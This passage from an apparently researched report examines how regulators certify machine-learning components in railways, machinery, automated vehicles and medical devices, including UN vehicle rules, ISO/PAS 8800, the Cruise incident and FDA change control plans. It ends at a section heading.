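Industrial standards are moving in a similar direction. The final draft of IEC 61508's Part 3 has new requirements for offline support tools of every kind, though its list of main changes does not mention AI. TR 5469 is nominally stricter. A language model that writes code for a stop function would be at level B1, and if an assessor put it in class III, TR 5469 would have no suitable set of methods for it. The railway approach avoids this problem by relying on checks of the finished code.

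### A conventional checker behind the detector

Railway developers who want a neural network on the train itself can also get around the table by using a version of the safety bag, in which a conventional program checks the network's findings before the train acts on them.

In *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023), Roßbach and Leuschel used a separate checker to test a neural network's detections of railway signs. The network searches the whole camera picture and reports where it has found a sign. The checker then uses classical image processing to test whether that part of the picture fits a written specification of the sign. This check is much easier to program by hand than a search for signs in a landscape, because the signs are standardised. On generated test pictures, the prototype removed many false detections and rejected few real signs. Roßbach and Leuschel called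 the results promising but thought more work was needed to see how well the method generalised.

A checker can only test claims that the network makes, so it cannot catch a sign that the network overlooks. Missing a sign that permits a higher speed is harmless if the train speeds up only after the checker has confirmed the sign, because the train will merely run slowly. Missing a stop sign or a person on the track is dangerous. To guard against missing a person, the checker would need positive evidence that the track is clear, for example from a laser scanner that measures the distance to whatever is ahead.

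If the scanner and a conventional program can provide this evidence on their own, the safety argument no longer depends on the network. The network might still recognise a hazard earlier and let the train brake gently, so that the conventional system makes fewer emergency stops. Under TR 5469, the network would have moved from level A1 to level C. If the scanner cannot tell a person from a bush beside the track, the developer has to rely on the network and address the four challenges again.

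### The EU's rule for machinery that learns

The European Union has meanwhile legislated on learned safety components without waiting for the standards. Its Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Manufacturers may assess most machinery themselves. The regulation removes this option for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and for machinery with such a system built in to perform a safety function. A notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national government, must take part in their assessment even if the manufacturer has followed every relevant European standard.

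The regulation also bars a self-evolving control system from making the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and requires that the machine can be corrected at any time to keep it safe. Software that makes safety decisions must record data about them, and the manufacturer must ensure that the data are kept for a year.

The wording is unclear about whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stopped learning before sale. If it does, the robot's camera must be assessed by a notified body. If the rule covers only adaptive components, which keep learning after sale, a manufacturer might avoid it by freezing the network. Technical guidance is weakest for adaptive components, which TR 5469 keeps out of safety functions. From January 2027, a manufacturer of an adaptive safety component will therefore have a legal procedure to follow but no agreed technical method for showing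 that the component is safe.

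## Automated vehicles gain approval under conditions, 2020 to 2026

In countries with type approval, carmakers could not sell a self-driving car until regulators had written a rule for it. The first international rule, UN Regulation 157, came in 2020, more than four years before the car industry had a safety standard for neural networks. Authorities approved automated driving without one, judging how the vehicle behaved and how its maker worked, and limiting where and how fast it could drive itself. By December 2026 the UN's vehicle forum had voted for rules that take the same approach to fully driverless vehicles, but its members had not agreed on how an authority should assess the AI inside them.

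### Lane keeping on motorways

Regulation 157 took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. They recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer needs approval from only one authority. The regulation covers systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods while the driver does something else. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must bring itself to a stop.

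Much of the system's safety comes from limits on where and how fast it may drive. Under the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), it may run only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists, physically separate opposing traffic and prevent other vehicles from cutting across. It should therefore never meet a crossing truck like the one at Williston. The top speed was at first 60 km/h, which in practice limited the system to traffic jams. Later amendments added heavier vehicles and then, from January 2023, speeds up to 130 km/h and lane changes, according to *UN R157* (2021) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

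At the higher speed, the car's perception system must recognise stationary obstacles from much farther away. One of the regulation's models of a competent response assumes a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and braking at up to 6 metres per second squared. On those figures, a car needs about 36 metres to stop from 60 km/h and about 136 metres, almost four times as far, from 130 km/h.

### What the authority examines

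The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and it must not be riskier than a car with a competent and careful driver. The manufacturer supports its claim that the system meets these requirements with four kinds of evidence.

The authority assesses most of the safety argument through an audit. The manufacturer submits a description of the system, its operational design domain and an analysis of the hazards that could arise from faults or from other causes, such as fog or a missed detection. It has to show that the system will not raise risk overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. The authority spot-checks hazards and simulates a fault in at least one unit. It also examines the manufacturer's safety management, meaning its procedures for designing, testing, updating and monitoring the system. Uber had no formal safety plan in 2018 and would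 presumably have failed this part.

On a test track, the car must avoid a stationary car, a motorcycle and a dummy pedestrian, and cope with a vehicle ahead that brakes hard. The authority chooses the exact speeds and positions, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune the car to a known test. Some trials must come close to the point where no car could avoid a crash.

The public road test lasts at least 16 hours, including at least five in heavy congestion and ten in flowing traffic. The system must not activate in a town, and it must obey changing speed limits and let other vehicles merge. The test is a useful check on ordinary behaviour but provides very little evidence about rare failures. Sixteen hours without a fault would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the system fails less than about once every five hours.

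After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the cars and report critical incidents to the authority. A British proposal of May 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would have the authority share each report with its counterparts within 14 days. In a related proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), carmakers and suppliers suggested that an authority consult other countries at least 30 days before approving a system that will operate there. Both proposals would reduce the risk that one lenient or badly informed authority decides for other countries.

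The auditor sees an outline of the software and a list of its inputs, but the audit rules set no requirements for a network's training data or error rate. Their only mention of learning is a requirement that manufacturers document the data processing if a system keeps learning. An authority could therefore approve a car without asking which images its pedestrian detector was trained on. This can be defended on the grounds that a car's behavior is what hurts people, but the track and road tests check that behavior in only a small number of situations, and the audit has to cover all the others. Auditors must know ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, neither of which explains how to judge a trained network.

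### A standard for the learned part

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 to fill this gap. It covers errors that a network makes even when everything is working, while ISO 26262 still covers ordinary software faults and hardware failures. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard, and companies follow it voluntarily.

Its AI safety lifecycle starts with the safety requirements that the vehicle's designers pass to the AI system. Developers refine these, justify their choice of technology, collect data, train the network and test it. They must also look for shortcomings in the data that could lead to a dangerous error, and trace every requirement on the data to a safety requirement. If the network meets its requirements only in some conditions, they must tell the vehicle's designers. The results of each step become evidence in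 an assurance argument, a safety case for the AI system.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for BSI, the British standards body. A car has to recognise stop signs on British roads:

| Level | What it has to achieve |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | miss no more than a set number of stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| AI system | detect a stop sign in its correct location in 95 per cent of video frames, once the car is within 80 metres |
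| Network | score at least 0.90 for mean average precision, in all listed levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign |
| Data | include pictures of every workable combination of these conditions |
| Test | measure how much haze the network tolerates before its score drops below 0.90 |

Converting miles to frames depends on how many stop signs the car will meet, how many frames the decision software needs before it acts, and how far the car takes to stop. Mean average precision is a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are real, and how well it locates them. Because the score combines all three, developers have to show that a score of 0.90 satisfies each of the original requirements.

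The data came from about 52,000 pictures of 43 types of sign, taken in Germany. Staff removed signs that Britain does not use. They found too few pictures with heavy rain, so they made artificial ones, partly with generative AI, and checked a random sample of them. They set aside a fifth of the pictures to compare candidate networks. People who had not worked on the network built another set for the final test and added hard cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and poor light. The chosen network scored above 0.90 until the artificial haze reached 0.5 on the test's scale. If that was not enough, the designers could limit self-driving to lighter fog.

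An assessor can follow this chain in either direction, but the example still leaves much to judgement. The listed conditions have 1,728 combinations, which makes more than 74,000 across all 43 types of sign. Unless many of these cannot occur, the dataset is too small to include even one picture of each. Hawkins does not discuss the fact that German signs mostly stand on the right of the road and British signs on the left. The network is supposed to be no worse in fog than a competent driver, but the haze test did not measure any drivers.

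### Supervised driving

Another UN rule, Regulation 171, took effect in September 2024 and covers systems that steer and brake while the driver keeps watching the road. It again requires both an audit and physical tests, and the manufacturer must declare what the system can and cannot do, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

The limits have loosened quickly. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) describes an amendment that lets the car start manoeuvres itself and skip some requests for the driver to hold the wheel. In 2025, BMW became the first manufacturer in Germany to gain approval for a hands-off system under the regulation (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). In January 2026, a UN working party backed a further revision that lets cars overtake without the driver's confirmation. Drivers can have their hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on it on all other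 roads, including city streets (European Transport Safety Council, *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, 2026).

The council considers this risky. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's delegate welcomed better driver monitoring but had reservations about the rest, because the systems might come too close to automated driving. The crashes of 2016 and 2018 support this concern, because Regulation 171 relies on the driver to catch what the network misses.

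European manufacturers can also apply for an exemption for new technology that does not fit existing rules. They must present test results showing that it is at least as safe as the rules require. A country's provisional approval applies only there unless other countries accept it or the European Commission authorises it. Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system reached European roads this way before Regulation 171 existed, and worked only on motorways that Ford had mapped.

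### Rules for vehicles without a driver

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum adopted two parallel texts on fully automated driving. UN Regulation 185 is for countries with type approval. Global Technical Regulation 26 has matching technical content, which countries such as the United States can write into their own systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists what manufacturers must provide:

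- an audited safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life
- results from simulation, test tracks and real roads, with proof that the test tools are credible
- continuous monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in use
- a recorder for safety-relevant data

Manufacturers must combine this evidence in a safety case that shows the vehicle is at least as safe as a competent human driver. A Japanese official who helped lead the drafting told the forum that the new rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Regulation 157 fixes the type of road and the top speed, whereas under the new rules the manufacturer defines the operational design domain and has to argue that the vehicle is safe within it.

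UL 4600 took this approach in 2020, but now an authority judges the argument. The approach suits a technology that changes quickly, but two authorities may reach different verdicts on the same evidence. The human benchmark is also open to interpretation. A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would let each manufacturer explain how it applies the idea of a competent and careful driver, either by modelling such a driver or by describing the right behaviour. In September, Britain also pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 had no matching instructions for assessing them (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

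Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

National rules differ mainly in how much a company must prove before its cars go on the road:

- **Great Britain** recognises Regulation 157 approvals, and the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2026) explains that the government keeps a list of vehicles it considers self-driving. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a fuller scheme, with a required level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The government will be able to attach conditions to an authorisation, and to suspend or withdraw it.
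- **China** has based its national regulation on the draft global text but added more detailed provisions, its delegate told the UN in January 2026. The month before, its industry ministry had approved two models that can drive themselves on specified roads. One may do so at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing, the other at up to 80 km/h in Beijing.
- **The United States** still has no federal approval. Companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA, and states decide who may operate them. In July 2026 NHTSA began a year-long consultation on new guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and remote assistance, but the guidance will be voluntary.

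### Cruise loses its permits

California had the strictest permit system in the country when it had to decide whether to withdraw a permit. In August 2023 the state let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

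Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had mistaken the collision for an impact on the side of the car. Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor side impact because it clears the road. Here the car had already stopped and the safest option was to stay still, so pulling over made the injuries worse. Any system that has to reach a safe state by itself, as Regulation 157 requires when a driver does not respond, depends on its perception being correct when an error could do the most harm.

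The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It called the cars unsafe for the public and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. The department said that Cruise had at first shown it video only up to the initial stop, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. Its lawyers later concluded that staff had tried to play the whole recording over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

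The regulator was thus able to revoke Cruise's permission within three weeks. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change their software. In 2024 it admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators and paid a $500,000 criminal fine, and that December General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. But those three weeks also show how much a regulator depends on the company for information. The data recorders and incident reports that the UN rules require should help, if authorities can get the data without relying on the company to select it.

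### Counting crashes

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, kept operating and has published the most detailed comparison with human drivers. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared its driverless cars' crashes over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, with police-reported crashes in the same cities, adjusting the human figures for unreported crashes. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse (95 per cent confidence interval 39 to 99 per cent) and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. In Waymo's later figures, which cover 127 million miles up to September 2025, the reduction in serious crashes was about 90 per cent.

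Insurance data support the same conclusion. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, counted liability claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo vehicles. They found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injury than for human drivers. Counting claims avoids the problem of unreported crashes and includes only harm for which Waymo might have to pay.

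These reductions are too large for the adjustments to explain easily, but Waymo employees helped write both studies, and the company chooses where its cars drive. The totals also pool several years of software versions, so they do not show how safe the current one is. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the writing of UL 4600, has argued that nobody can yet say how driverless cars affect the number of deaths. At the national average, human drivers would cause only about 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison. An average can also hide new kinds of failure, such as driving on with a pedestrian under the car, which a person who had just hit her would probably not have done.

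Regulators are looking for warning signs they can measure without waiting for rare crashes. In October 2026, the European Commission told the UN group about research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study of human drivers. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.88, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Authorities could monitor such a measure from the first week of service. Researchers still need to test whether it predicts the crashes of driverless cars, which may fail in other ways.

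### One network for the whole drive

Salay and colleagues advised in 2017 that the car standard should not allow end-to-end networks, which turn sensor data directly into driving commands. Developers have since built them anyway. Wayve, a British company, bases its system on one, and Tesla replaced much of its hand-written driving code with neural networks in 2024.

No UN rule forbids end-to-end systems. Siddartha Khastgir, quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls the new regulation technology neutral. An end-to-end system can win approval if its maker shows that the vehicle behaves safely. However, some evidence requirements in the older rules assume a conventional design. Regulation 157 requires a diagram that includes perception and decision-making, and an account of how each input affects the system's behaviour.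 A developer with one large network can draw a single box and measure how the network's output changes with its input, but may have no intermediate steps to explain.

Japan raised the subject of end-to-end systems with the UN group in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of Japan's paper, these systems respond flexibly to traffic and have less need for expensive detailed maps, but it is hard to see how they reach a decision, reproduce what they did, or find the cause of an accident. Investigators at Tempe could trace the error to one rule in Uber's software, whereas with an end-to-end network they might have had only the camera images and the brake command. Japan proposed that the group first identify the issues, then discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules.

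Also in October, the Netherlands proposed that authorities audit how a manufacturer manages data, training, testing and changes, so that they would not have to approve every new version of a model. This would remove a burden, since developers may retrain their networks often, but authorities would have to trust that a good process produces a good network each time.

Authorities lack the expertise for either kind of audit. When Britain and Germany proposed a UN group on AI in 2025, they warned that approval authorities "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how manufacturers develop AI, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025). The group set out to review existing practice and write guidance. In January 2026 Canada urged experts not to consider regulation mature enough, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA* (2026), while Sweden said in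 March that authorities would eventually need to know how to assess AI. By June the group had only a draft, and GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026) records its request for a one-year extension to June 2027. The objection period for Regulation 185 ends in January 2027, so authorities may receive their first applications for driverless vehicles before they have the guidance.

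## Medical devices that may change after approval, 2019 to 2026

The Dutch proposal for cars, that authorities audit how a company retrains its networks instead of approving every new version, has a precedent in medicine. Since the end of 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a medical device together with a list of planned changes. The manufacturer can then retrain a network and release the new version without another application, if that version passes tests the FDA agreed to in advance. By 2026 the agency was also working out how to judge devices built on large language models, which can give too many different answers to test in the usual way.

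### Locked algorithms

The FDA described the problem in an April 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. Until then it had typically approved "locked" (frozen) algorithms. Manufacturers had to apply again if they changed an algorithm in a way that significantly affected its performance, and the FDA expected many cases of retraining to require a new application. This gave companies a reason not to retrain their networks, even when they had better data.

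Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA's commissioner, suggested that even periodic updates by manufacturers might delay the benefits of software that learns in use, MedTech Dive reported. The discussion paper divided adaptation into two stages. An algorithm first learns how to change its behaviour, and the new version then goes into use, so the change can be tested before it reaches users.

The FDA warned that it might need new legal powers, and Congress granted them on 29 December 2022 in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. This section lets a manufacturer make a change without a new application if the change follows an approved **predetermined change control plan**. RAPS dates the first radiology imaging software with such a plan to February 2023. The FDA gives detailed advice in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and the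 current version dates from August 2025.

### How a plan works

A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists each change. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the network, test it and release the update. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, separately and in combination.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes in chest X-rays and moves suspicious images up the queue so that a radiologist sees them sooner. The manufacturer wants to retrain the network to find more misplaced tubes and work with more X-ray machines. The FDA leaves the performance figures blank, so the numbers below are illustrative.

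1. The manufacturer lists both changes in the plan. It also states how often it will update the software, whether every hospital will get the same version, and whether a person or a program will install it.
2. After approval, it collects pictures from a new machine and has experts establish where each tube really is. It keeps the test pictures away from the people training the network, and they should generally come from different hospitals.
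3. It retrains the network by the method in the plan.
4. It tests the result against a limit set in advance. Suppose the original network found 90 per cent of misplaced tubes, and the plan requires the 95 per cent confidence interval on the new machine to lie wholly above 85 per cent. If the network finds 360 of 400 misplaced tubes, the interval starts at about 87 per cent and the update passes. If it finds 352, or 88 per cent, the interval starts just below 85 and the update fails.
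5. If the update passes, the manufacturer releases it, tells users what has changed and monitors how it performs. If it fails for a reason that the manufacturer cannot resolve, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release it.

The tests must also cover whatever the update was not supposed to change. A network can find more misplaced tubes by flagging more X-rays, but the extra false alarms would delay care for other urgent patients. The plan therefore needs a limit on false alarms.

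The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each update with both the original device and the version it replaces. Suppose the plan required only the second comparison and allowed each update to lose two percentage points of accuracy. Five updates could then lower the network's accuracy by ten points without failing a test.

The main risk is that nobody outside the company has to see the results before release. In the example, a network that really finds only 85 per cent of misplaced tubes would still pass about one time in 40. If the company trained ten such networks and tested each on fresh pictures, there would be about a 22 per cent chance that at least one passed. Reusing the same pictures would make the test even less reliable. A complete record of failed tests would help an inspector notice if the company had tested many networks or reused pictures.

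### Changes that need a new application

A change made under a plan has to keep the device within its intended use. The FDA's hypothetical examples show where it draws the line:

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding-tube software | retraining to find more misplaced tubes, and support for more X-ray machines | also looking for a collapsed lung |
| Intensive-care monitor | fewer false alarms, with sensitivity kept within a set margin | claiming to predict a crisis before it starts |
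| Skin-lesion software for doctors | phones whose cameras meet a minimum standard | a thermal camera, or a version for patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | retraining for patients with a particular condition | the same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

The feeding-tube software would need a new application even if it detected collapsed lungs as accurately as misplaced tubes, because the FDA had never reviewed that function. In the ventilator example, the plan covered the change, but the manufacturer did not follow the agreed test. A company that departs from its plan may be selling what the law calls an adulterated and misbranded device, and the government can seize it or seek an injunction.

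Another rule limits how changes to one product can affect the clearance of later ones. Most AI devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, which requires a manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already authorised. If the older product has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new one with the version that the FDA reviewed. Otherwise a competitor could base its case on a network whose test results the agency had never seen.

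The guidance also covers software that retrains and updates itself. The FDA says it will consider plans for automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for them. But *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for monitoring medical AI, reports that devices on the market are generally still locked after authorisation. So far, then, plans have mostly allowed a series of frozen networks, each with its own test results, rather than networks that adapt continuously.

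*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, for example, describes how the developers of Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, retrained the software under a plan included in its original authorisation. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the first. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the developers checked that the update was not worse for particular groups of patients.

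Other regulators have taken up the idea. The American, Canadian and British agencies published joint principles in 2023, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has since finalised its own, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for changes that the manufacturer defined at the first assessment. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be, and that the EU's separate medical device regulation has no direct equivalent. A manufacturer could therefore comply with one law and still be unsure whether it complies with the other.

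### How many devices, and how well tested

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), and 76 per cent were in radiology. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that the FDA authorised ten in the decade after 1995 and 253 in 2024. When the list had 1,247 entries, 96 per cent had come through 510(k) clearance. The true total is probably higher, because the FDA finds devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms and warns that the list is not comprehensive.

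There seems to be no official count of devices with change control plans. The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices gives each device's name, maker, date, submission number, medical field and product code, but not whether it has a plan. The FDA wants public summaries to describe the plans, so a reader could count them by going through the summaries.

Public summaries of FDA-cleared AI devices contain little about testing. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025) examined the summaries for 691 devices. Only 53 reported a prospective study, in which researchers define the test before collecting the patients' data, and six reported a randomised trial. By that measure, the trials behind PAPNET and IDx-DR were unusually thorough. But nearly half of the summaries did not describe the study design at all, so the FDA may have seen better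 evidence than the public did.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) linked 60 of 950 devices to 182 recalls. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A recall does not always mean that patients were in danger, since the remedy may be a routine software correction. But so many early recalls suggest that more testing before release would have found some of the faults.

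Injury reports are a poor guide to whether a network is getting worse. Lin and colleagues found 489 reports of adverse events, which involved only 36 of the 691 devices. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database cannot capture gradual decline, because it is not a reportable event. Suppose a hospital buys new X-ray machines and its software's sensitivity to misplaced tubes falls from 90 to 85 per cent. Each additional miss looks like the misses that doctors already expected. The hospital would need about 250 confirmed cases of misplaced tubes to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall. If one X-ray in 50 shows a misplaced tube, it would have to check about 12,500 X-rays. A change control plan can require this kind of monitoring, which may be one of its main benefits.

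### A language model with a narrow job

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI devices at its first meeting in November 2024, and discussed those meant for mental health a year later. In December 2025 the agency cleared UpDoc, a diabetes app. The app's maker announced the clearance in June 2026 and described the app as the first cleared medical software with patient-facing large language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A pathway for clinical AI developers opens* (2026).

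Patients talk to UpDoc by voice or text, and it guides them through changes to their insulin dose. Steptoe's *The FDA cleared its first patient-facing LLM* explains that the language model only handles the conversation. A fixed algorithm calculates the dose, following a treatment plan set by the patient's doctor. UpDoc is available only on prescription, for people with type 2 diabetes. The FDA put it in the same product category as drug dose calculators, which have no language model.

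These conditions turn a model that can talk about almost anything into part of a product with one intended use. An assessor can test the dosing algorithm by ordinary methods, much as a certifier can test the monitor that supervises a neural network in an aircraft. The weak point is the step where the model passes information from the conversation to the algorithm. If a patient says "one-forty" and the model records a blood sugar of 240, the algorithm may correctly calculate a dose for the wrong number. A design like this therefore needs checks on that information, such as asking the patient to confirm the reading.

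There is some disagreement over whether UpDoc counts as a language-model device. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* states that the FDA had authorised no such devices by September 2026. The agency's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* did not identify language-model devices in 2025, though the FDA planned to start doing so.

### Testing a model like a doctor

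Most proposed uses of language models are harder to confine. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments. The agency acknowledged that its usual method, testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs, may not work when the range of both is too large. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the passage.

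The paper would grade devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. An app that explains a test result to a patient would presumably need less evidence than one that orders treatment. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, the evidence would come in two stages, modelled on how clinicians earn their credentials. The first is large-scale benchmark testing of safety, clinical skill and other qualities. The second is confirmation in more realistic conditions, by one or more of five methods:

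- running the device on past cases
- running it alongside normal care without letting it affect patients
- having it talk to people trained to play patients
- having clinicians judge its answers
- a prospective study, which not every device would need

The comparison with doctors has limits. Examiners can test a medical student on a small sample of topics because people who pass tend to share much common sense that nobody tests. A language model might pass the same exam and then make a mistake no doctor would. Benchmarks can also measure only the kinds of conversation their designers thought of.

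The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for continuous monitoring afterwards. Critics on the two sides disagree most on this question. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports grading devices on the two scales but warns that a badly calibrated system could delay useful products and discourage investment. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) describes an FDA pilot as letting medical AI reach patients first and prove its safety later. As with Pap smears, monitoring can reasonably replace some testing only if there is time to correct an error before it does harm.

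Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reported that some lawyers doubt the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. In the United States, the states license doctors and the FDA regulates products. Gottlieb, now outside government, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic hospitals build and use themselves. He thinks these models should be regulated, but not as commercial devices, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

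In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on which tools that support doctors' decisions do not count as medical devices. The makers of exempt tools would not need the FDA's approval, regardless of the quality of their evidence. Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, reports that the revision could lead to wider use of language models in radiology.

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments offering a wide range of advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Britain has not settled on an approach either. In October 2026, British and FDA officials were still discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

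Change control plans may also be hard to use for these devices. The maker of the feeding-tube software decides when to retrain its network and can describe the change in advance. But when a company rents a language model, the supplier may change or withdraw it, which is also a problem for railway developers who use one. The company could repeat its tests on each new version, but it would probably have to apply for approval again if a version behaved in ways the plan did not cover.

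## Which arguments, accidents and pressures changed positions

The FDA approved a neural network in 1995, more than 20 years before aviation and industrial committees began writing methods for assessing one. Better methods, accidents, commercial pressure and legislation might explain why positions changed when they did. Dates rule out some of these explanations because the supposed cause came after the change. Statements by the people involved are better evidence but are scarce, partly because standards committees keep most of their discussions confidential.

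| Decision | What came shortly before | Reason given by people involved |
|---|---|---|
| FDA approves PAPNET, 1995 | the maker's trials | the design and the test data |
| Pennsylvania publishes guidance for testing automated cars, 2018 | the Tempe crash | the crash |
| ISO and IEC write TR 5469, published in 2024 | carmakers and others adopt neural networks | older safety standards had no usable guidance on AI |
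| Congress allows planned changes to medical devices, 2022 | the FDA warns that it may need new powers | retraining would require too many new applications |
| EASA proposes rules for AI, 2025 | the EU passes its AI Act | the Act's requirements |
| Railway committee keeps its restrictive grades, 2026 | the same Act | no mature standards for verifying AI |

### Testing the four explanations

What the available methods can verify explains the limits that regulators set well. The railway committee is a good test of this, because rail companies presumably want to use neural networks as much as other companies do. The committee still kept its grades, but it had few objections to AI tools whose output engineers can check by the old methods. The aviation draft, ED-324, likewise sets its limit near the point where testing can no longer demonstrate the required failure rate.

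Improvements in methods explain the timing less well. Aviation's W-shaped process is far more thorough than the guidelines Nabney and colleagues published in 1997, but those guidelines already contained many of its basic ideas, such as strict control of the training data. By 2018, though, neural networks could do valuable jobs, such as recognising pedestrians, that hand-written programs did badly.

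Commercial pressure may have played a part, but it is harder to document. Myklebust, who takes part in the work on IEC 61508, gave one of the few inside accounts in a 2024 online seminar. According to the slides by Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), *AI and Functional safety*, leadership of the standards work had passed from consultants to large companies. Siemens and NVIDIA convened the work on the general standard, and NVIDIA convened the work on TR 5469. Many companies train and run neural networks on NVIDIA's chips, so NVIDIA has an interest in the result. That makes commercial influence plausible, but the slides do not link the new leadership to any change in the text.

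Accidents mostly changed how authorities and companies supervised automated vehicles. Pennsylvania officials cited the Tempe crash as a reason for their guidance, Uber rebuilt its safety organisation, and California suspended Cruise's permits after its car dragged a pedestrian. None of these crashes led a regulator to reject learned perception itself. The UN adopted its first rule for automated driving within about two years of the Tempe crash. The rule bans automated driving on roads with crossing traffic, which would have prevented the Williston crash, but that does not show that its drafters had Williston in mind.

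The work began before the legislation. EASA set up its AI task force in 2018, the year the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI first met, and the European Commission did not propose the AI Act until April 2021. The Act may still have influenced IEC 61508. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article by two experts from a German occupational safety institute, appeared while TR 5469 was still a draft. The experts expected the Act to create a major need for standards, but wrote that the revision of IEC 61508 then under way made no provision for AI. By 2025 the draft revision covered two of the three classes of AI.

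*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022) predicted that the Act would lead to a harmonised or replacement version of IEC 61508 by 2024, most likely one that was open to AI. The standard did move in that direction, but later than predicted. The timing fits the explanation that the Act prompted the change, but it fits the progress of TR 5469 and the new leadership equally well.

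### How a committee produces a standard

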